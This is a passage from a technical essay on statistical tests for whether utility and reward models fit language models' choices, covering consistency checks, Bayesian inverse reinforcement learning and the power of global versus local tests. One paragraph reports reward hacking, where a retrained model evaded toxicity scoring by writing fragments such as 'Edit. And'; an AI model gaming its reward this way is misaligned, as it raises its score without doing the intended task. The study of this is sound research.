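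A rough calculation shows how much this weakened the test. Noise alone reached $67 in 38 percent of simulations, which implies that it typically produces a T of about $65. If all answers were equally noisy, a single answer would have a standard deviation of about $370, and T would have to exceed about $93 for a rejection. A persistent error of $28, as large as Claude's whole T, would raise Qwen's typical T only from $65 to $71, so the test would almost always miss it. The lack of a rejection in five Qwen groups is therefore weak evidence that Qwen's answers are consistent.

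Noise also inflates T, so Qwen's 44.9 percent for hotels overstates its persistent error, though much of that figure is persistent. In 9 of Qwen's 12 hotel comparisons, the direct answer and the item prices disagreed by at least a quarter of the average listed price, even at the low end of the confidence interval. No other system had as many comparisons with a disagreement that large.

### Local tests of the same answers

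T does not show which answers disagree. In the flight example, T would be $10 whichever of the three answers was out of line. Adding 35 consistent answers about other flights would reduce T to $2.81, even though the answers about the original pair would disagree just as much.

Ford and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of local test, neither of which requires fitting utilities. One compares the direct answer with the difference between item prices. In the example, the direct answer is +$10 and the item prices imply −$20, a difference of $30. The other compares the direct answer with a sum of smaller steps. Suppose there is also a medium-speed flight for $310. The language model answers that the medium flight could cost $15 more than listed when compared with the slow flight, and that the fast flight could cost $15 more than listed when compared with the medium one. The steps add up to $30,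 but the direct answer was $10.

Each test rejects consistency when the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The difference combines three averages, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their variances. In the example, with a standard deviation of $20 per answer and 15 calls per average, the interval is about $30 ± $18, so the test rejects consistency. With a standard deviation of $40, the interval is about $30 ± $35, which includes zero, so the test does not reject.

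A reversal in the last column means that the item prices favored one offer and the direct comparison favored the other, with both confidence intervals excluding zero.

| System | Direct answer against steps, rejected | Direct answer against item prices, rejected | Reversals against item prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 of 96 (68.8%) | 41 of 48 (85.4%) | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 of 96 (53.1%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 4 |
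| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 96 (38.5%) | 40 of 48 (83.3%) | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 of 96 (39.6%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 of 96 (55.2%) | 42 of 48 (87.5%) | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 of 96 (6.2%) | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 1 |

For every system, the worst disagreement was between the two kinds of question. An analyst could avoid it by using only comparison questions, but for most systems the steps would still not add up reliably. Qwen had 6 rejections out of 96, close to the 5 or so that a consistent system would have by chance. Because of Qwen's noise, the test could also have missed real disagreements.

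In another experiment, Ford and colleagues split four simple changes, such as a larger apartment, into as many as 16 steps. For GPT-OSS, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps rose from 8 percent of price with two steps to 36 percent with 16. Some of this growth comes from noise, because a sum of 16 independent averages has four times the standard deviation of a single average.

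The global test statistic T is still needed alongside the local tests because it can combine many small disagreements. For apartments, only 6 of GPT-OSS's 18 local tests against item prices rejected consistency, but the global test rejected it in all three groups (p < 0.001).

### How large a misfit matters

With enough calls, these tests would probably reject every real system, however small its misfit. If the persistent disagreement in the flight example were only $1, the local test would almost never detect it with 15 calls per question. With about 4,600 calls, it would reject consistency half the time, although few travelers would care about a $1 difference.

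The p-value should therefore be reported with the size of the error. Gemini's smallest flight error was $4.40, or 1.2 percent of price, and its p-value was below 0.001, as were the p-values for most hotel groups with errors of 20 percent or more. Ford and colleagues report T in dollars and as a share of price for this reason.

How much a misfit matters also depends on the purpose, as David Draper argued. Across the six systems, 19 comparisons reversed the preferred offer. Twelve were about flights, six about apartments and one about hotels, even though hotels had by far the largest errors relative to price. Hotel prices ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night, so an answer could be wrong by $100 and still favor the same room. An agent might therefore do well at picking the better hotel offer, but it would do badly at naming a fair price.

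Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give an even clearer example of the difference between significance and size. They tested whether pairwise choices could come from a single ranking plus noise that is the same for every item. Under that model, if a system prefers A to B 80 percent of the time and B to C 60 percent, it must prefer A to C at least 80 percent of the time. They measured the average shortfall from this requirement and used a bootstrap to calculate how large it would be by chance.

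They ran the test on seven open-weight models, and it rejected a single ranking even when they kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A single ranking still described Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of city populations very well, with a shortfall beyond chance of only 0.02 percentage points, but it described OLMo 3 7B's judgments of moral dilemmas poorly, with a shortfall of about 9 points.

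The test also does not apply directly to the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because they let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Their model predicts that A beats B 84 percent of the time but beats C only 69 percent of the time, which breaks the requirement even though the ranking is clear. Their model cannot produce a cycle, in which a system usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in the moral judgments of GPT-OSS 20B.

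*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports high predictive accuracy and frequent violations of coherence in the same data. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A coherent system should choose better versions at least as often as worse ones. On average over 16 system settings, only 59.5 percent of the seven-point curves of choice frequency never dipped as the versions improved. Yet a simple model that used the version number ranked held-out choices correctly 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the version numbers.

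Counting dips treats a tiny dip the same as a large one. The base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained to follow instructions, passed on only 10.1 percent of curves. But curves that never dip could account for 96 percent of the variation in its choices, one of the highest figures in the study, so most of its dips were small. The dips were also unevenly spread across topics, which the average pass rate does not show. Without reasoning, the systems passed on 68 percent of curves about life and species but only 38 percent of those about personal freedom.

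### Rankings and dollar amounts

A language model can have high held-out accuracy and still give inconsistent dollar amounts, because accuracy depends only on which offer it favors, not by how much. Suppose the dollar differences a model gave in direct comparisons were always exactly twice those implied by its item prices. Every comparison would still favor the same offer as the item prices, so one ranking would predict all of the model's choices. But the dollar amounts would disagree for every pair that was not tied, and Ford and colleagues' test would reject consistency given enough calls.

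This distinction affects some of the best-known results from the ranking method. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They obtained such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate depends exponentially on the differences between these curves, so small errors in utility become large errors in the rate. If a is 0.5, an error of 0.35 in b doubles the rate. Utilities typically run from about −2 to 2, so an error of that size is small and would change the predicted choice only for pairs that were already close. Held-out accuracy could therefore stay high while the exchange rate was wrong by a factor of two. To check the rate itself, an analyst could offer GPT-4o trades with ratios of lives above and below the estimated rate and see whether its preference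 switches there.

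## Reward functions inferred from a language model: a narrowing posterior is not a good fit

Mazeika and colleagues looked for the single set of utilities that best fits a system's choices. Often many sets fit almost equally well, and a single estimate doesn't show how much they disagree. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each output or outcome, from an agent's behavior. The Bayesian version, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir developed in 2007, calculates a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one.

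The posterior over reward functions is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, where the likelihood of a function is the probability it assigns to the observed behavior, usually through a softmax choice rule. Suppose an analyst considers only two reward functions and gives them equal prior probability. The first assigns probability 0.9 to each of three observed choices, and the second assigns 0.5. Their likelihoods are 0.729 and 0.125, so the posterior probability of the first is 85 percent. A third function that the analyst never listed has zero posterior probability, however well it predicts the choices.

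### Pairs of outputs in place of choices

A language model writing a paragraph does not choose from a short list of options, so an analysis needs a proxy for its choices. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used pairs of texts. They trained copies of small open models, including versions of Pythia, SmolLM and Llama, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Each original and its trained copy then continued the same prompt for about 20 tokens. The analysis treats the copy's text as the one the copy preferred.

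The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + … + θ_dφ_d(o), where the features φ come from the language model's internal representation of the text o. The probability P of preferring the copy's text to the original's follows the softmax choice rule, with a fixed inverse temperature α. Each weight has a normal prior centered on zero.

The copy's text counts as the winner even when it is the more toxic one, because no system ever compared the two texts. The fitted reward therefore describes whatever separates the copy's writing from the original's. If the training also changed the copy's tone, the inferred reward would include tone. The researchers do have the rare advantage of knowing the true reward, because they trained the copy on it.

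### Five rounds of evidence

Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured narrowing by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which is lower when the posterior is narrower. Because their approximation treats the weights as independent, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. The table compares the five-round procedure with a single round for Llama 3.2 1B.

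| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Ranking of single texts by toxicity (0.5 is guessing) | 0.795 | 0.832 |

The posterior narrowed a great deal, but the reward predicted the pairs no better. Its ranking of single texts did improve somewhat.

The posterior also narrowed less than the fall in the log-determinant suggests, because the log-determinant adds up a small change in each of many weights. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B's representation, the typical standard deviation fell by about 16 percent. Llama 3.1 8B's log-determinant reached −1,285, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models' rewards are easier to identify, but that model has twice as many weights, and its posterior is wider per weight than the smaller model's. Exact Bayesian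 updating would give the same posterior whether the data arrived at once or in rounds, so the gap between the two columns must come from different amounts of data or from the approximation.

They write that if the posterior widened, this would flag conflicting data or a misspecified reward. In this model, however, that alarm cannot go off when the fitting works properly. Each pair adds to the precision of a weight (one divided by its variance) an amount proportional to

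α² × (difference in the feature)² × P(1 − P)

averaged over the posterior. This is never negative, and at a given P it is the same whether the pair agrees with the reward or contradicts it. It is largest when P is 0.5, so pairs that the reward cannot predict narrow the posterior fastest.

### Growing certain of the wrong reward

Suppose a system likes answers of about 100 words, and prefers them to both 50-word and 150-word answers 90 percent of the time. An analyst assumes that reward rises or falls steadily with length, so the only unknown is the weight w on each extra 50 words. Three quarters of the analyst's pairs compare 50 words with 100, and the rest compare 100 with 150. The longer answer therefore wins in 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70 percent of pairs, and the best-fitting weight is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

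| Pairs | Standard deviation of w | Predicted share for the longer answer (95% range) | Real share, 50 against 100 words | Real share, 100 against 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.218 | 60–78% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 67–73% | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 69–71% | 90% | 10% |

With 10,000 pairs, the analyst is almost certain that w is close to 0.85 and therefore that the system prefers longer answers. The predictions are off by 20 percentage points for one kind of pair and 60 for the other, and collecting more data does not reduce these errors. The reward still picks the winner in 70 percent of pairs, not far below the 75 percent in the detoxification study.

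Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the member of the family closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average loss in log-probability from using the wrong distribution. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that this needs stronger assumptions than statisticians usually make. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version for models whose log-likelihood is concave, when the prior rules out the true parameter. The closest member may still fit poorly. The width of the posterior measures how much the data distinguish between members of the family, and only a comparison with the behavior itself can show whether any member reproduces it.

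### What the diagnostics can detect

Bou and colleagues also used the posterior to flag texts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured the posterior variance of the resulting text's reward. This variance separated texts with and without the keywords with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58 on the same task. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training texts in feature space.

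The variance is a useful warning that a text is unfamiliar, but it does not test fit. For a text with features φ, it equals the sum of each weight's variance times the square of the feature. The researchers had rescaled the features to average zero on the training texts, so this sum is itself a distance from the training average, and a correlation near 1 is almost guaranteed. The correlation should be nearly as high for a reward fitted to random labels. For the same reason, the variance can show that a keyword is unusual but not whether the reward depends on it. An analyst could check that by scoring the same text with and without the keyword.

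The accuracy and calibration results do bear on fit, because they compare predictions with the pairs, but the evidence from them is mixed. The reported Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) was 0.053 for Llama 3.2 1B. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, it gives the actual winner a probability below 0.5, so the squared error is at least 0.25. With 24.8 percent of pairs ranked wrongly, the Brier score cannot be below 0.062. The accuracy and the Brier score must therefore come from different probabilities, and the good calibration curves may not describe the predictions that gave 75 percent accuracy.

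Another result suggests overconfidence. By the third round, the reward gave one option a near-certain probability of winning in at least half of the pairs. If that certainty were justified, nearly all the errors would fall in the other half, where accuracy would have to be no better than chance.

On helpfulness, a second task with its own reward model, the posterior again narrowed without a matching improvement in fit. Going from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B lowered the log-determinant from −778 to −1,184, but accuracy on pairs rose only from 72.5 to 72.9 percent, and the calibration error grew from 0.033 to 0.044.

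In the most demanding test, Bou and colleagues trained the original Llama 3.2 1B on the reward inferred in each round. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. With the round-one reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

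Like the free-running simulations in the inspection game, this test generates new behavior from the fitted model, so it can expose errors that predictions on existing pairs miss. In the length example, a model trained on the inferred reward would write longer and longer answers, which the real system disfavors. Training used only the posterior's average, so the later rewards worked better because that average had improved, not because the posterior had narrowed. The test is still limited, because many rewards that penalize swearing would reduce toxicity. A stricter version would compare the retrained model's texts with the detoxified copy's on features the training did not target, such as length, topic or how often the text trails off.

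### Learning from the pairs the reward gets wrong

The same research group used prediction errors more directly in *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025). They call a pair a failure if the fitted reward ranks its two texts wrongly or scores them almost equally. They add a second component to the reward, train it only on the failures, and require a clearer separation between the two texts. The threshold for a failure changes during training, so the method corrects obvious errors before subtle ones.

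This improved accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on 10,000 human-labeled comments. The failure-aware reward classified 1,001 comments correctly that the standard reward got wrong, but made new errors on 457. The corresponding counts were 403 and 155 for insults, but 31 and 24 for threats, a difference that chance could easily produce. A model retrained on the failure-aware reward wrote toxic text about 6 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the standard reward and 4 percent for the true one.

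Patel and colleagues also measured the distance between each inferred reward and the true one, after removing differences in scale and starting point. F1 in the table is a classification score that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

| Method (softmax version, Pythia 410M) | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified from true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
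| Failures identified from the reward's own errors and near-ties | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that predicted best was the farthest from the true reward. The paper's text reports that this version was the closest, but its table does not support that. The version closest to the true reward used labels that an outside auditor would usually lack, and it classified no better than the standard method.

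Patel and colleagues prove that the extra requirements on failures shrink the set of rewards that the method accepts, and conclude that the distance to the true reward cannot grow. The first claim is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the requirements can exclude the true reward. If a system is indifferent between two texts, the true reward scores them equally, so a method that requires a clear gap rejects it. They acknowledge that their criterion may mistake such ambiguity for error. Failures would be more informative if the analyst first looked for what they have in common. In the length example, 150-word answers appear in a quarter of all pairs but in three quarters of those that the reward ranks wrongly, which suggests a reward that peaks at some length instead of rising with length.

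### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

Even a flexible family of rewards needs an assumption about how reward leads to behavior. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in this assumption are harmless. With a softmax choice rule, a wrong inverse temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. It is the only mistake guaranteed to preserve the reward's ranking of all policies, where a policy is a rule for acting in every situation. If the analyst needs only the best policy, the softmax model still works for any agent that takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes.

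Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the size of the errors. They define a distance between two rewards that is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that for any continuous choice rule, including softmax, two rewards that are nearly the maximum distance apart can produce almost identical behavior.

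When β is 1, a system choosing between A and B picks A 51 percent of the time if A is worth 0.04 more than B, and 49 percent of the time if A is worth 0.04 less. If the model has no position term, a two-percentage-point effect of menu position is enough to reverse the inferred goal. Requiring rewards to be large does not help, because adding 100 to both, for example, makes them large without changing any choice.

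Mistakes about how an agent values the future can be worse. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or take a two-step detour, and it values a reward one step later at 0.90 of an immediate one. Add 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the second. The agent behaves as before, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 calculates 90 − 95 = −5, so the detour looks worse by 5. If both changes are ten times as large, it looks worse by 50. The agent behaves the same under all of these rewards, but the observer sees them as very different goals. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in this factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. The detoxification study avoids this problem by treating each text as a single choice, but an analysis of an agent carrying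 out a long task could not.

These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that prior knowledge about plausible rewards may exclude some of them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also constructs small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the choice model. Skalse and Abate reply that one of these assumptions, that a single reward fits best, fails in most real problems. A prior like the one in the detoxification study does single out one reward, but when several rewards fit the behavior equally well, the choice between them comes from the prior.

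The analyst also can't simply learn the choice rule from the same data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer both the reward and the choice rule from behavior. An analyst can still refit the reward under several plausible rules, such as softmax with and without a position effect, and check which conclusions hold under all of them. If two rules predict the choices equally well but imply opposite preferences, their accuracy is not evidence for either preference.

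## How often global tests miss an error confined to a few situations

In the answer-length example, the pairs that the reward predicted worst made up a quarter of the data. A real system may depart from a goal-based model in a much smaller share of situations. A constructed case with known true probabilities shows how often each kind of test would detect such a departure.

### One deviating type among a hundred

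A system makes 10,000 choices between pairs of portfolios, 100 for each of 100 question types. The fitted model values the two portfolios in each pair equally, so it always gives option B a probability of 0.5. This is correct for 99 of the types. In the remaining type, where the question mentions a famous fund manager, the system picks B with probability 0.8. Every test below is two-sided with a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent.

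The simplest global test compares the total number of B choices with the predicted 5,000. The real system averages 9,900 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.8 = 5,030 B choices. The standard deviation of the total is sqrt(10,000 × 0.25) = 50, so the error moves the total by only 0.6 standard deviations. The test rejects the model when the total is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 5,000. Its power to detect this error is about 9 percent, only slightly above the 5 percent rate at which it would reject a correct model.

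The calibration tests do no better, because every prediction is 0.5. The reliability diagram has a single point, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test becomes the test of the overall share, with the same 9 percent power. The slope of the recalibration regression cannot be estimated, since logit(0.5) is 0, and Spiegelhalter's test gives every choice a weight of zero. Calibration tests would help only if the fund-manager questions had their own prediction, such as 0.55.

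The sum of squared standardized residuals has no power, because at a predicted probability of 0.5 every standardized residual is 1 or −1 and the sum is 10,000 whatever the system does.

Scores based on predictive accuracy barely change either. Using the true probabilities would raise the geometric mean probability of the actual choices from 50.0 to 50.1 percent. This small average gain adds up to strong evidence over the whole data set, which the true probabilities typically make more than 100 million times as likely.

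### Tests of order

Suppose the 100 fund-manager questions come one after another, which is the best case for a test of order. Their standardized residuals average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the product of two neighbors averages 0.36. The 99 such pairs add about 35.6 to the sum of products. The lag-1 statistic divides the sum by sqrt(9,999), or about 100, so it rises by only 0.36, and the power is about 6.5 percent. If the fund-manager questions are scattered at random, only about one pair of them will be neighbors, and the power is 5 percent. The runs test gives nearly the same results, because it also counts agreement between neighbors over the whole sequence.

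### A posterior predictive check on the share

Suppose the analyst now estimates a single probability of choosing B for all questions, using a flat prior. A posterior predictive check on the overall share of B choices will never reject this model, because the model was fitted to that same share. A check on the mean could not reject the normal model for the same reason.

A prior centered on 0.5 lies between this check and the ordinary test. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* works through the normal version of the problem, in which the posterior mean gives a weight ρ to the data and 1 − ρ to the prior. If z is the ordinary standardized deviation of the share, its standardized distance from the simulations is

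z × (1 − ρ) / sqrt(1 + ρ)

When ρ is 0, the model fixes the probability at 0.5 and the check is the same as the ordinary test, which has 9 percent power. When ρ is 0.5, the analyst's prior has a standard deviation of half a percentage point and gets as much weight as the data. The formula then multiplies z by 0.41, and the check detects the error in about one of every 75,000 data sets.

The check can detect the error if it uses a different statistic. For each simulated data set, the analyst finds the question type whose count of B choices is farthest from the expected count. When the model is correct, that largest gap is typically 13 or 14 choices, and it reaches 18 only about 4 percent of the time. In the real data, the gap for the fund-manager questions is about 30.

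### Sorting the choices by type

A chi-square test over the 100 types sums the squares of their standardized deviations, as Foster's test did for the 12 prompt versions. If the model is correct, the total averages 100 and exceeds 124.3 in 5 percent of data sets. The fund-manager type is expected to have 80 choices of B, but the model predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so the type's deviation is 6 and its square is 36. The total therefore averages about 136, with a standard deviation of about 17, and exceeds 124.3 in about 74 percent of data sets.

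This depends on grouping the questions by the right types. Suppose the analyst instead groups them by the hour they were asked, and each of the 100 groups happens to contain one fund-manager question. Each group then has an expected count of 50.3 instead of 50, and the power falls to 5 percent. Lehmann and Romano note more generally in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* that a chi-square test has no power against any error that leaves the probability of every cell unchanged.

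Types that are too fine also weaken the test. If the analyst splits each type into ten subtypes of ten choices, the fund-manager questions fill ten of 1,000 subtypes. Their combined contribution is about the same as before, but the other 990 add far more noise, and the power falls below 20 percent. With one choice per type, the test becomes the sum of squared residuals, which has no power.

Another option is to look only at the most extreme type. The Bonferroni correction for 100 tests requires a p-value below 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which a type meets if it has at least 68 choices of B, or at most 32. The fund-manager type has at least 68 in more than 99 percent of data sets.

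A local test that uses only the fund-manager questions rejects when B is chosen at least 61 times, which practically always happens. Just 20 fund-manager questions would be enough for 80 percent power.

The test of the overall share needs far more choices. If the choice probability differs by d from the predicted 0.5 in a share f of the choices, the total shifts by 2fd × sqrt(N) standard deviations, where N is the number of choices. For 80 percent power, N must be about (1.4 / (fd))². With f = 0.01 and d = 0.3, that is about 218,000 choices, of which 2,180 are fund-manager questions. Halving f quadruples the number of choices required.

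### Varying the size, spread and amount of data

The table gives power, in percent, for variations on the example. Each variation has 100 equally common types, so a study of 1,000 choices has ten of each. The aimed test combines the types known to deviate.

| Choices | Deviating types | Probability of B there | Overall share | Chi-square over types | Largest deviation, corrected | Aimed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
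| 10,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 9 | 74 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.70 | 7 | 28 | 72 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.60 | 51 | 79 | 49 | over 99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.52 | 98 | 29 | 9 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 47 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |

Among the tests that don't require knowing which type deviates, none is best in every row. The test of the largest deviation is best when one type is badly wrong, the chi-square test when ten types are moderately wrong, and the test of the overall share when every type is slightly wrong in the same direction. If five of the ten types in the fourth row had a probability of 0.6 and the other five had 0.4, the errors would cancel in the total, and the power of the overall-share test would fall from 51 to 5 percent. The other figures in that row would stay the same.

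The zero in the sixth row comes from the correction for 100 tests. With ten choices per type, even ten out of ten gives a p-value of 0.002, which is above the required 0.0005, so the test can never reject. A small study with many types can easily have this problem, and the analyst can check for it before collecting data.

### Why every test favors certain errors

We can represent an error as a vector with one coordinate per type, giving that type's deviation in standard errors. The error in the main example is (6, 0, 0, …, 0), which has length 6. The test of the overall share measures only the vector's component in the direction where all types deviate equally. In the main example, this component is 6/10 = 0.6 of a standard deviation, the shift calculated above. The test cannot detect any error whose coordinates add up to zero.

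Other tests can detect deviations in more directions, but covering more directions lowers their power to detect an error in any one of them. Lehmann and Romano prove that if the overall size of the deviation stays fixed while the number of types grows, the power of the chi-square test falls toward its false-alarm rate. For example, suppose the system picks B with probability 0.65 in the fund-manager type, a deviation of 3 standard errors. A test of that type alone has 83 percent power, a chi-square test over five types that include it has 62 percent, and one over all 100 types has 15 percent.

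A better test cannot avoid this trade-off altogether. Janssen (2000), in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests*, proved a limit that applies to any test whatever. Take any set of errors at right angles to each other, such as errors in different types, each with length K. If α is the test's false-alarm rate, then

Σ (power against error i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α) × (exp(K²) − 1)

The right-hand side does not depend on how many errors are in the set. A test's total extra power therefore has a fixed limit, and the analyst can only choose how to divide it among the errors.

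To prove the inequality, let φ be 1 when the test rejects the model and 0 otherwise. If the model is right, φ has variance α(1 − α). The likelihood ratio for an error is how many times more probable the data are under that error than under the model. Subtracting 1 from this ratio gives a quantity whose covariance with φ is the power against that error minus α. For errors at right angles, these quantities are independent, and each has variance exp(K²) − 1. The squared correlations of φ with a set of independent variables cannot add up to more than 1, and rearranging this gives the inequality.

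K = 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.6 in one type with 100 choices, and it makes the right-hand side 0.0475 × 53.6 = 2.55. If there are 100 types and a test has the same power against an error in each, the square of its power above 0.05 can be at most 0.0255 per type. Its power can then be at most 0.05 + 0.16, or 21 percent. With 1,000 types of that size, the limit is 10 percent. A test can exceed these limits for some types only by having less power for others. It can have 50 percent power for at most 12 types, however many types there are.

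The limit restricts tests only when errors are moderate. At K = 3, it no longer restricts a test over 100 types, and at K = 6, the length in the main example, it is far too high to matter. The test of the largest deviation detects a deviation of 6 more than 99 percent of the time, whichever of the 100 types it is in, so the 9 percent power of the overall share reflects a poor choice of test. When one unknown type has a probability of 0.6, the low powers of 9 and 10 percent in the table are partly unavoidable.

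Janssen's theorem also covers omnibus tests, which statisticians designed to detect any kind of error. With enough data, these tests detect any fixed error. But some errors are so small that the sample can only just reveal them. Janssen showed that, at every sample size, the power to detect such errors hardly rises above the false positive rate, except for a limited set of kinds of error. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, compares the observed and predicted cumulative distributions at the point where they differ most, and is mainly sensitive to a shift in the median. Janssen writes that "every statistician knows" that finite data cannot separate infinitely many possibilities, and advises analysts to find out which errors the tests in their software detect best.

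*On the lack of power of omnibus specification tests* (Escanciano, 2009) extended this to tests of regression models. These tests have substantial power against small errors only if the errors lie in a particular finite-dimensional space, which the researcher usually does not know. Escanciano shows how to estimate that space for one common family of tests, so researchers whose test fails to reject can find out which errors it could have detected.

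In *Specification testing*, Delgado (2008) describes the smooth tests that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937 as a compromise between an omnibus test and a test aimed at one kind of error. The analyst chooses a few directions in advance, measures the deviation along each, and sums the squares. The chi-square test over five types is an example. For a language model, the directions could be the position of an option, the wording of the question, the presence of a default and a few topics. Choosing directions where earlier studies found misfit makes the test more sensitive to those errors, but it will tend to miss errors nobody has thought of.

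### Many moderate deviations

Sometimes several types deviate, but none by enough to pass the Bonferroni correction, and the chi-square test misses them because it pools them with the types that fit. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a statistic for this case from John Tukey's idea of comparing the number of significant tests with the number expected by chance. In Tukey's example, a psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level, though chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

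Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels instead of only at 5 percent. For each level a, it calculates

sqrt(n) × (share of p-values at or below a − a) / sqrt(a(1 − a))

where n is the number of tests, and it takes the largest value over the levels. Suppose seven of the 100 types have p-values of 0.015 or below, but none is below 0.0005. No single type is significant after correction, but chance would produce only 1.5 such p-values on average. At a = 0.015 the formula gives 10 × 0.055 / 0.1216 = 4.5. An approximation in the paper puts the 5 percent cutoff for 100 tests at about 3.2, so the analyst rejects the model.

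Donoho and Jin show that when deviations are small, the most informative level at which to look for an excess of types is twice the deviation. If each deviating type is off by 1.5 standard errors, that level is 3. Many correctly predicted types reach 1.5 by chance, so an excess there is harder to detect. Few deviating types reach 3, but correctly predicted types do so much more rarely.

Donoho and Jin (2004) prove that, as the number of tests grows, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, without needing to know the number and size of the deviations as that test does. Testing only the largest deviation works just as well when deviations are very rare, but worse when they are somewhat more common. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found similar ranges for regression models with many possible effects. Very roughly,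 their results suggest that with 100 types, the chi-square test is close to the best choice when ten or more types deviate, the test of the largest deviation when three or fewer do, and higher criticism in between.

These results apply to very large, possibly enormous, numbers of tests. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations, 1,000 of a million tests deviate by about 1.2 standard errors. Higher criticism should detect this pattern as the number of tests grows, but at the most informative significance level the expected signal is 1.6, below the roughly 2.3 that chance alone produces in the statistic. With ten billion tests, the signal is still only 2.3, against 2.5 from chance. In a typical language model study with about 100 types, the choice between higher criticism and its alternatives probably matters less than the choice of types.

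The version that Donoho and Jin recommend for samples of moderate size can miss an error confined to one type. It skips all p-values below 1/n, because very small p-values can make the original statistic vary widely even when the model is right. With 100 types, it skips every p-value below 0.01, including that of the fund-manager type in the main example, which is typically around one in a billion. An analyst who uses this version should also run the test of the largest deviation.

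### The case for global tests

Global tests are still useful because analysts often don't know where the misfit is. Escanciano describes omnibus tests as econometricians' primary tools for this situation. In the main example, an aimed test is powerful only if the analyst has already thought to check fund managers. A test aimed at questions about bonds would have a 5 percent chance of rejecting the model, compared with 9 percent for a test of the overall share.

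Global tests also detect diffuse misfit, which local tests often miss. In the fifth row of the table, every type has a probability of 0.52. No single type looks unusual, so the test of the largest deviation has 9 percent power, while the test of the overall share has 98 percent. A slightly wrong inverse temperature or a small general preference for the second option would produce this kind of error.

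A single global test also needs no correction for multiple tests and gives the analyst no opportunity to pick the most striking of many results. Lehmann and Romano prove that, in large samples, no test with the same false-alarm rate has better worst-case power than the chi-square test against errors of a given length. Someone who regards all directions of error as equally likely and equally important has no reason to prefer a different test.

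Global tests are less neutral than they seem, which weakens this defense. The guarantee for the chi-square test takes the types as given, but the choice of types determines which errors the test can find.

The analyst could test both the overall share and the largest deviation, splitting the 5 percent false-alarm rate equally between them. In the diffuse case, the power of the overall-share test would fall only from 98 to 96 percent. In the main example, the test of the largest deviation would still detect the error more than 99 percent of the time.

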